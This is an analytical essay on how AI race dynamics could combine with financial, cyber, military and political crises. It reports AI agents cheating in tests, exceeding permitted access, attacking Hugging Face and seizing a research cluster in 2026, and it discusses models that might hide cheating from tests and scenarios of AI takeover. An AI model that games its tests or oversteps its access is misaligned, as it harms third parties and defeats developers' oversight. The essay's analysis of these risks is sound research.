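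The Anthropic incidents point even more clearly to inattention. The company found all three within two days of starting to look. It said that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, was "taken aback" by how long the companies took to notice (quoted by Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

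Inattention can result from haste, since people preparing a launch have little time to read old test records, but it can also happen in a company with no rivals. Competition clearly makes the remedy more expensive. OpenAI said that its security work after the attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", and both it and Anthropic paused some training, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Before an accident, a company in a race has a strong incentive to avoid such costs and delays.

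### Whether customers pay for alignment

A more optimistic view is that competition promotes alignment. Businesses don't want agents that cheat or attack strangers, so a company that sells reliable models should win customers and be able to afford more safety research. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that after the incidents, security was "definitively" becoming more important when companies choose technology suppliers. OpenAI's experience also partly supports this view, because the safeguards that worked so well in its later experiments were ones it had built for paying customers.

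But OpenAI hadn't used them in the test that led to the attack, where no customer would have noticed the difference. OpenAI was testing the model for its own purposes, and the attack harmed Hugging Face, which wasn't buying it. This is a small example of Gan's hazard externality.

A company also gains little in the market from removing a fault that tests don't reveal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is caught cheating in 10% of tests, and its developer trains it until the figure falls to 1%. The model may have learned not to cheat, or it may have learned to cheat only in ways that the tests miss. Customers see the same 1% either way. If the developer spends another six months finding out which is true, it can't show customers any benefit from the delay, and a rival that skips this work can sell an apparently identical product sooner.

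Markets usually correct hidden faults after the first accidents, through lawsuits, recalls and lost sales. This works for a car with bad brakes because the first crashes kill few people and the manufacturer can fix the remaining cars. It works much less well if a fault appears only once an AI model is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Pressure from customers probably makes models more reliable in everyday use, but it gives companies little reason to look for this kind of fault.

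### Learning from stronger models

Another argument for moving quickly is that some problems show up only in stronger models. Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023 for this reason, and Gan's case for a later pause partly relies on it. The chatbots of 2023 were too weak to mount an attack with hundreds of agents, so nobody could have used them to study how agents organise one.

This is a good reason to build a stronger model, but not to build the next one before studying the first. OpenAI published its findings about the July attack on August 26 and had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11. Outsiders had barely two weeks to examine its account before the launch, and by then none had established how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says it was already applying some of the lessons to its next models, including by rewarding agents that recognise an impossible task and stop.

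### From an incident to a catastrophe

The incidents of 2026 did little damage. The attack on Hugging Face didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products, and it hurt nobody. This could lead people to conclude that they can fix AI's faults as they appear, as they have with most technologies.

The way the attack ended gives some reason for doubt. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, but OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until July 19. By then, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained control of a research cluster. Amodei fears that a group of agents could take over the internet. Such a group would have to be more capable than these agents, but it wouldn't have to be worse aligned. Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot,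 and possibly the last one, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Such an attack is still far from a global catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that the harm would have to spread widely, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and people would have to be unable to recover, and that each step needs separate evidence. In July the harm reached only a few organisations. Hugging Face cut the agents off, OpenAI could stop the tests because the agents were running on its own computers, and both companies recovered.

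Loss of control would probably also require AI systems to keep running after their developers tried to shut them down and to pursue an aim that outlasted a single task. Even then, human extinction would require much more, since people live all over the world in very different circumstances and some could adapt to a severe disaster. People might also lose control permanently without a sudden disaster, by gradually handing over important decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back, though they can delegate a great deal without reaching that point.

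Haste could weaken several of these protections at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after a serious incident there is a 10% chance that the harm spreads widely, then a 10% chance that attempts to stop it fail, and after that a 10% chance that people can't recover. The chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. If haste doubles each figure to 20%, the chance of all three rises eightfold, to 8 in 1,000. A modest loss of care at every stage could therefore raise the risk more than a large loss at a single stage, unless failure at one stage already makes failure at the next almost certain.

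## How an AI race could combine with other crises

To contain an AI disaster, people would need working power grids, solvent governments and rivals willing to share information. Another crisis could take any of these away, and an AI race could help cause that crisis. Researchers who study polycrisis have a theory of how trouble in one system spreads to others, and several authors have used similar reasoning to argue that AI could lead to catastrophe without a single decisive event.

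### Slow stresses and fast triggers

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) explains a crisis as the result of slow stresses and a fast trigger. Stresses build up over years or decades and weaken a system's ability to recover. A trigger takes only days or months and pushes the weakened system out of its normal state. Before the financial crisis of 2008–9, for example, house prices had risen too far and banks had come to depend on one another through complicated investments. The collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers then started a cascade of defaults.

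A system can be pictured as a ball in a bowl. Stresses make the bowl shallower, so a smaller knock can send the ball over the edge. The ball may roll back, or it may settle in a new position that is just as stable but worse for people.

A crisis in one system can reach others in several ways:

- Common stresses weaken several systems at once. An ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances.
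- A common trigger sets off several crises. Russia's invasion of Ukraine did this to energy and food.
- In a domino effect, one crisis causes or changes another. Government spending during the Covid-19 pandemic helped to trigger inflation.
- In a feedback loop, two crises keep worsening each other. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic worse.

Lawrence and colleagues give arms races as an example of runaway feedback. They also describe a larger loop in which economic turmoil brings nationalist leaders to power, and those leaders cooperate less with other countries, which adds to the turmoil. An AI race could become part of this loop, because limiting the speed of AI development in both the United States and China would require the two countries to cooperate.

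The theory helps researchers describe these connections but doesn't measure them. Lawrence and his co-authors are certain that today's crises are connected but acknowledge that it is unclear exactly how. The World Economic Forum's maps of global risks show which risks experts expect to occur together, not which ones cause the others. *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* leaves open whether the world is in a polycrisis at all.

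### Crises that bring cooperation

Some critics consider "polycrisis" a fashionable word that hides capitalism's role in the world's troubles. Others point out that crises have always overlapped. In *More than a buzzword?*, Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues (2025) defend the concept but want researchers to examine who holds power as well as how crises feed one another.

A more important objection for AI is that crises also prompt cooperation and invention. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report accidents whose radiation could cross borders. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Lawrence and colleagues' definition of a crisis requires actual harm, so it excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis and other near misses, which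 may be the events most likely to make rivals cooperate.

Countries have also failed to cooperate in past crises. In the 1930s, governments responded to the Depression by raising tariffs against one another. During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought up most of the early vaccines, and countries did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 countries since 1870. They found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, but not after an ordinary recession.

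Countries seem to cooperate more easily when none of them has to give up an advantage. Promising to report nuclear accidents didn't make any country weaker, but slowing AI development might. By this reasoning, a serious AI accident would be more likely to lead to rules on reporting accidents than to limits on the speed of development.

History also makes recovery look easier than it may be, because nobody can study a crisis that left no survivors. Repeated crises might weaken societies' ability to respond. *Both adaptive and transformative capacities are necessary to navigate global polycrisis* finds that many of the capacities societies use to adapt can reduce a polycrisis but are also vulnerable to it. Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis can dampen another but think escalation is more common, though they haven't counted cases.

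### Arguments that bring in AI

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the most modest claim. They assume that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change already threaten humanity, and that AI, even without human-level abilities, can make these threats more likely or weaken the response to them. An AI arms race could draw money and attention away from other dangers, encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and make a nuclear first strike more likely if the rivalry became military. Some defences against these threats were already poorly funded. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that the UN's Biological Weapons Convention had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of the average McDonald's restaurant.

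The weakest part of the argument is the inference that these separate effects raise total risk. AI might also help people design vaccines or repair software, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they don't assess the net effect.

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that accumulated harms from AI could cause a catastrophe. Her premises are that AI will cause many harms that people could survive one at a time, that these will spread and amplify one another through connected economic, political and military systems, and that each will leave society less able to recover. Eventually a modest shock could cause a permanent collapse.

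She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, false information has destroyed trust, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with problems at home to work together.

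The claim that the collapse would be permanent is doubtful, because past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. But the world economy also recovered from the pandemic, and was larger in 2021 than before it began. She acknowledges that researchers still have to model these feedbacks and check the models against history.

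The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales goes further into why AI's harms would make each other worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. His main reason for the second claim is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest:

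- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Constant emergencies could use up money, staff and patience.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it.
- False information could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

AI could lead to catastrophe in three ways, and competition matters most in the first. Companies and governments that refuse to hand decisions to AI lose to those that do, until AI systems make most of the important choices and nobody can take them back without falling behind. In the second, a few people or countries gain lasting control over everyone else. In the third, AI systems seize power, which would be easier in a society that had already lost much of its ability to resist.

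Bales calls this last part of the argument speculative, and it is clearly the weakest. He also assumes that change will be slow enough for people to follow. That assumption could fail if companies automate AI research and progress becomes much faster, and a sudden loss of control would then be a greater worry than slow accumulation. He deliberately focuses on cases that go badly, though he notes in a footnote that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation. He aims to show that the danger deserves investigation, so he does not estimate how likely it is.

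In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge examines the collapse of states over about 5,000 years. He argues that states built on domination compete by arming themselves and taking more from their people and land. This enriches a small elite but makes the society fragile, until war, disease or a change in climate breaks it. Kemp sees nuclear weapons and AI as products of a similar contest among small, powerful groups. He thinks a collapse today would be worse than earlier ones because weapons are deadlier and few people could feed themselves without trade.

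It is difficult to draw conclusions about a single global economy from the collapse of ancient states. Kemp says that many ordinary people lived better after their rulers fell, so his argument that a modern collapse would be a catastrophe depends mostly on what has changed since then. Arms races and inequality also often grew together in the historical cases, which makes their effects hard to separate.

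These arguments are less independent than they may appear, because Bales presents his paper as complementary to Kasirzadeh's, and Kemp is affiliated with the institute where Lawrence and Homer-Dixon work. None of the researchers measures how strongly an AI race affects another crisis. Current events in finance, infrastructure, military decisions and jobs provide some evidence about these effects.

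### Finance

The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI is adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026), the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and a customer.

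Competition encourages companies to spend before they know whether the spending will pay off, because if they wait, rivals may reserve the chips and electricity first. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The commitments make sense if revenue keeps growing very fast, but they leave little room for slower growth.

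A financial crash could make the race more dangerous. A company short of cash has a strong reason to release its next model early and cut work that earns nothing, including some safety research. Its government might relax rules to protect jobs, pensions and the country's lead in AI. If the crash hit American companies harder than Chinese ones, the gap between the two countries could also shrink. In the Armstrong model, a smaller gap tends to make the leader less careful.

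It could also slow the race by making chips and data centres harder to finance. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*, November 2026), and was slightly lower on December 4. But there was little sign that spending had slowed. Nvidia reported on November 17 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*), though that quarter ended before the worst of the falls.

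The dot-com crash suggests that even a severe market crash might not stop AI development. Between 2000 and 2002 the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value and many telecoms companies went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground and internet traffic kept growing. AI chips wear out faster than cables, but they would keep working for some years, and whoever bought them from a bankrupt company could use them cheaply. A crash would therefore probably slow the growth of computing power more than it would slow research on existing machines.

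A slowdown caused by a crash also differs from pacing. If companies respond by laying off safety researchers, they lose much of the benefit that delay brings in Gan's model.

Financial dependence on AI can weaken rules even without a crash. The Bank of England said that share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect, so a strict limit on the speed of AI development could make prices fall. When shares fell on November 5, investors' worries included the possibility that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026). As more savings and debt come to depend on AI, politicians risk more by slowing it down.

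### Cyberattacks and infrastructure

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, so they do not appear to be the beginning of a story like Kasirzadeh's.

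AI may have contributed indirectly. Organisations are rushing to fix software flaws that AI has discovered, and a rushed fix can break something else. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such fixes. In polycrisis theory's terms, the surge in newly discovered flaws is a stress shared by many systems, which could make several fail at about the same time without any attack.

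A faster race adds to this stress by giving defenders more flaws to repair in less time. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by six to seven months in hacking skills, which suggests defenders have about that long before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best. The delay helps only if hospitals, banks and power companies can finish the repairs before it ends, and many can't easily take old equipment out of service.

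AI companies are vulnerable to the same failures. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, points out that AI needs reliable electricity and communications, so an attack on a power grid could also disable the AI that an army or government uses to respond.

A large attack might speed up the race or slow it, depending on whom people blamed. If officials blamed a foreign state, they would probably want stronger AI quickly and might skip some tests to get it. If they blamed an AI company's carelessness, they would be more likely to demand restrictions. The July attack on Hugging Face was of the second kind, and the pauses and bills that followed it are probably the best evidence for Bales's suggestion that accidents can lead to caution. Investigators were able to trace that attack to OpenAI, but the source of a more destructive one might stay uncertain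 for weeks, and governments would have to act during that time.

### Military and nuclear decisions

*Converging Risks* describes how AI could make an unintended war more likely. Analysts may not be able to trace how an AI system reached a warning, so they could mistake a malfunction for an attack. Faster analysis creates pressure to respond before anyone has checked it. A strike on an ordinary command centre could look like an attempt to disable nuclear weapons. Leaders can't undo a strike once the first missile has landed, and they may escalate to avoid looking weak.

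The Federation of American Scientists doesn't consider any of this inevitable. It thinks the main danger of current systems is how people interpret and act on their output, rather than machines starting wars on their own. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, funded the Federation's report. More than 300 people attended the workshops behind it, but its account of escalation is still based mostly on reasoning from earlier crises.

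In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. How reasonable such a judgement is depends partly on relations between the two countries. A hypothetical system might detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack that day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If a confrontation raises the chance of an attack to 1%, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. These figures are invented, but they show why a false alarm is much more dangerous during a crisis, even if the equipment is no worse.

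An AI race could make other crises more dangerous by increasing tension and putting unreliable tools into use too early. The Federation of American Scientists notes that military organisations often measure success by how fast they adopt AI, which rewards them for fielding systems before they know how those systems behave under stress. It also thinks the race could itself cause instability if leaders came to believe they could never recover from falling behind. They might then speed up development, drop safety limits or attack a rival's data centres.

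War could both speed up and slow down the AI race. A government at war would probably take control of the most capable models, keep them secret and put military needs ahead of testing. But a war over Taiwan would also cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips. The race would continue for some time with the chips each side already had, under less supervision and with less money for anything except winning. A near miss would be better, because leaders who had come close to war might agree on limits on AI.

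### Jobs and political trust

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report suggests that the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could also explain some of the gap.

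These numbers are far from the mass unemployment in Kasirzadeh's story, but young graduates who can't find a first job may still lose faith in the political system. Bales draws on historians and economists who argue that inequality leads to conflict by creating a group of ambitious people with no way to succeed. A race could make this worse by giving employers more capable AI faster than workers can retrain, and by leaving governments less time to adjust taxes and benefits.

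The evidence on AI and false information is more mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. But Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' opinions on an economic policy in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden manipulation Kasirzadeh describes therefore looks harder than open argument, at least on one issue over two months.

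Distrust could weaken AI rules. A divided legislature passes fewer laws, and voters who distrust officials may not believe a warning about AI. Leaders who come to power by blaming foreigners have little reason to negotiate limits on AI with other countries. But anger about jobs could slow the race more directly than fear of extinction has, because voters who have lost work to AI have a personal reason to support taxes on it or oppose a new data centre. Such policies might reduce the number of chips in use without making any model safer, and companies could build elsewhere.

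### A scenario with linked and unlinked crises

The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* explores how the world might look in 2040 by searching for conditions in different global systems that reinforce one another. It assumes that the state of each system makes some states of the other systems possible and rules others out. To show more simply why these interactions matter, the example below follows one chain of events and gives each step a probability. The figures are invented for illustration and cover the ten years to the end of 2036.

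1. AI companies fail to earn enough to repay their debts. Lenders stop lending, and share prices collapse.
2. To revive the economy and stay ahead of China, the US government weakens its rules on AI. Companies dismiss many of the people who check their agents' work.
3. A group of AI agents, or criminals using a stolen model, disrupts electricity and payments in several countries for weeks.
4. The United States and China each suspect the other. Amid the confusion, a confrontation over Taiwan turns into a war.

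Suppose each step depends only on the one before:

| Event | Overall chance | If the previous event happened | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crash | 25% | – | – |
| Weaker rules | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Major disruption of infrastructure | 10% | 24% | 4% |
| War between the United States and China | 5% | 23% | 3% |

The overall chances are calculated from the other columns. For example, the chance of a crash is 25%, and rules weaken in 60% of cases with a crash and 20% of cases without one, so the overall chance that rules weaken is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 30%.

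If the four events were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.04%. With the links, it is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.24 × 0.23, or about 0.83%. The full chain is 22 times as likely, even though each event's individual probability is unchanged.

Links between the events also raise the chance that none of the four happens in a decade, from 45% to 56%, because linked events tend to occur together. People in such a world could go a long time without trouble and overestimate how safe they are.

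The links make the chain 22 times as likely, but they raise the chance of catastrophe by much less, because most wars in this example happen without the other three events and the overall chance of war stays at 5%. A war might, for example, have a 2% chance of becoming a global catastrophe by itself, but a 10% chance if it follows the other three events, when governments are short of money and hospitals have only just got their power back. The links would then raise the total chance of catastrophe through war from 0.10% to 0.17%, an increase of about 60%. If war were equally dangerous in both cases, the links would make no difference to the total. The argument therefore depends on Bales's second claim, that harms are worse in combination, and not only on crises tending to happen together.

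The result also depends on the direction of each link. Suppose that a crash made governments stricter, so that the chance of weaker rules after a crash was 10% instead of 60%:

| Version | All four events happen | Catastrophe through war |
|---|---|---|
| Independent crises | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Linked crises, where a crash weakens rules | 0.83% | 0.17% |
| Linked crises, where a crash strengthens rules | 0.14% | 0.10% |

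In the last version, the chance of war falls to 4.5%. The one reversed link offsets the others, so the total danger is almost the same as if the crises did not affect each other.

After large crashes, Congress has usually tightened the rules for the people it blamed. It regulated the sale of shares after 1929, company accounts after the dot-com crash and the Enron scandal, and banks after 2008. But these laws dealt with fraud and reckless lending, and the one that followed the dot-com crash put no limits on the internet. After an AI crash, Congress might likewise regulate AI companies' debts strictly without regulating their models.

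## Other readings of the same trends

Competition between companies and states over AI could be intense without being the main danger. Some researchers expect society to absorb AI slowly, even if the models improve quickly. Others think competition protects people because it keeps any one developer from dominating them. Many politicians and investors fear losing the race, or delaying AI, more than they fear the race itself.

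### Slow adoption and resilience

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their main reason is that a technology changes little until it has passed through four stages:

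1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn the method into products.
3. People and organisations decide to use the products.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change to make the most of them.

A race between developers speeds up invention and perhaps product development, but has less effect on how quickly people and organisations then adopt the technology. In slides about the essay, Narayanan gives the example of factories, which had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because companies could expose them to real traffic only as fast as was safe.

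Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use rather than its development. If so, slowing the leading companies by a year would prevent little harm, and governments would do better to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. If the race argument is right, however, an extra year of safety work before each new model would matter a great deal.

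Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want to measure progress towards it. But they still think people and organisations set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They would ask how to speed up the trials. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics for paying too little attention to such bottlenecks. They regard alignment as only one of many defences and resilience as the most neglected. RAND (2026) also recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy.

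The best evidence for this view is the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, yet forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. The American economy was also fairly normal in mid-2026, with unemployment below 5%, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The shortfall in white-collar jobs would fit this view less well if AI caused it.

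### Who adopts AI first

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy software that predicts sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors had already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. They could do this without anyone installing software or retraining staff.

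The forecasters care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI better than anyone and can put a new model to work immediately, so the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital hardly apply to them. The 2025 essay is weakest on these adopters because it leaves military AI out of its analysis and treats arms races as a problem for particular sectors to regulate.

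Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, but recent evidence counts against this. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of American critical infrastructure, faster than operators can protect against the risks. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, cited by Jackson, almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of AI agents, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing them. These findings make resilience look more urgent, but they also undermine the main reason to expect that society will have time to build it.

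The evidence on AI-driven research is more evenly balanced. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. In a test of whether agents could do AI research by themselves, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. But the companies' own figures show agents doing a fast-growing share of the research there, under human direction. These findings are compatible because much AI research is work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster or raising a score. If people supply the ideas, AI could speed up research considerably without having any original ideas itself.

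The attack on Hugging Face is also hard to reconcile with the claim that harm comes mainly from widespread use, because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack.

*AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that slow adoption doesn't protect against every kind of risk, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue separately against trying to keep dangerous models out of people's hands. They argue that restrictions would gain only a few months because the core techniques for building AI are widely known. Governments that wanted more time would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control where researchers could work. Narayanan adds that such restrictions make the eventual shock more sudden, because society gets no practice with the technology before it spreads.

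A few extra months could still help defenders, and resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their position is therefore a good argument for spending much more on resilience, but a weaker one against slowing down.

### Competition as protection

A single developer with no rivals might build AI carefully and then use it to rule everyone else. That would be a catastrophe even if the AI did what its owner wanted. Dictators have always relied on soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey, but sufficiently capable AI could replace many of them.

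Even optimistic stories about AI can end with power concentrated in a few hands. In the good ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a committee from the US government and an AI company controls superintelligence. Pethokoukis notes that the scenario itself raises the possibility of the committee using loyal AI systems to stay in power more or less as a dictatorship. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues had already warned in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the prevailing vision of AI tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

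Some people expect competition to prevent a catastrophe. They argue that if several developers have AI of similar strength, none can dictate to the rest, and that rivals have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. They also argue that a competitive market spreads good tools widely, so a small company can defend itself with AI as capable as an attacker's.

They also suspect that many safety measures would concentrate power further, and not only by burdening start-ups. Narayanan argues that defences against superintelligence often require giving more power to both companies and governments.

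Some evidence supports this view. No company has yet pulled far ahead, and a Mozilla report cited in Mint's *America versus China* puts the best open-weight models only 4.4 months behind the best American closed ones. OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack also led Anthropic to find its own incidents, which a monopolist might never have looked for.

If this view is right and competition protects people, the world becomes safer as rivals catch up with the leader. The race argument implies the opposite, because in the Armstrong model the leader tends to become less careful as its lead shrinks.

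Models of AI races leave out much of what defenders of competition care about. Most count a disaster as a loss and a working AI as a success, so they would treat a careful monopolist's takeover of the world as a safe outcome. The models also leave out the possibility that one developer's AI could limit the damage done by another's.

The defenders of competition leave out at least as much. Defence may be harder than attack, whatever tools both sides have. Someone who releases an engineered virus, for example, has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to protect whole populations. Rival AI systems may also share faults, such as the cheating that AISI found in all five models it tested, and so fail to detect one another's misbehaviour. Competition also prevents a monopoly only while no company has a decisive lead. If AI starts to improve itself, one company's small lead could grow until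 its rivals can no longer compete, so the race could produce the concentration of power that competition was supposed to prevent.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on defence. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of causing a global disaster. The chance that one developer gains lasting control over everyone else is 15% if it has no rivals, 5% if there are three developers and 1% if there are ten. The table gives the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens, assuming they are independent:

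| Developers | If rivals cannot stop each other's disasters | If rivals stop three quarters of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 5.8% |

Three developers are safer than one or ten if rivals can't stop each other's disasters, but ten are slightly safer than three if rivals usually can. Nobody knows how often one company's AI could contain another's. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents in July, but only after they had broken in, and a more capable group might have been harder to remove.

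### The danger of losing

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to build it before China did. He also wanted a large lead for safety, because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could slow down at the critical moment. The investor Marc Andreessen had already written in a 2023 essay, quoted by Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

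The same belief now guides American policy. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's concern that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Hegseth's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". No AI company has admitted so openly to trading safety for speed, so Hegseth's statement also supports the race argument's claim that rivalry makes people accept more danger.

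The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) that America's enemies won't slow down just because the US government does. In another column, he wrote that "not much" could stop AI's advance or slow it significantly. Both can be true if American rules can slow American companies but not AI as a whole. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with earlier technologies but also opposes slowing down, arguing that adversaries would keep improving their means of attack.

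Three factual claims support this position: that a lead in AI turns into lasting power, that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down, and that Chinese leadership would do great harm. Comparing that harm with a catastrophe that kills everyone requires a value judgment, so people who agree on the probabilities could still disagree about the policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing down would cut the chance of such a catastrophe from 10% to 6% but raise the chance of lasting Chinese dominance from 10% to 25%. Slowing down would then be worthwhile only to people who consider Chinese dominance less than about 27% as bad as the catastrophe (4 divided by 15).

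The claim that a lead in AI brings lasting power depends on how much AI differs from other technologies. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power, and which every developed country has today. If AI is like that, coming second would not be a disaster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously make up for weaknesses in manufacturing, energy or alliances. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make up for all of them.

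The fear of losing is most reasonable between these extremes, where AI is strong enough to win a war but not to escape its owners' control. An AI that could disable an enemy's power grid and communications might fall in this range, as might a more capable successor to Claude Mythos.

McGee, in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, describes another way to lose the AI race, in which the United States keeps the best models but falls behind economically. American companies plan to spend more than $1 trillion on data centres by 2030 in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese companies put "good enough" AI into factories, hospitals and logistics. If McGee is right, racing to build stronger models would do little to keep the United States from falling behind.

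### Whether China would overtake

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. These companies save money by distilling American models, copying methods that others have already tested, reading published research and sometimes stealing secrets.

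The effect of an American slowdown would depend on its form. If companies held each model back for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the American lead might hardly change. If the government limited computing power or the use of AI in research, the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a large cut in computing power would slow progress less than one might expect, and China is also short of chips.

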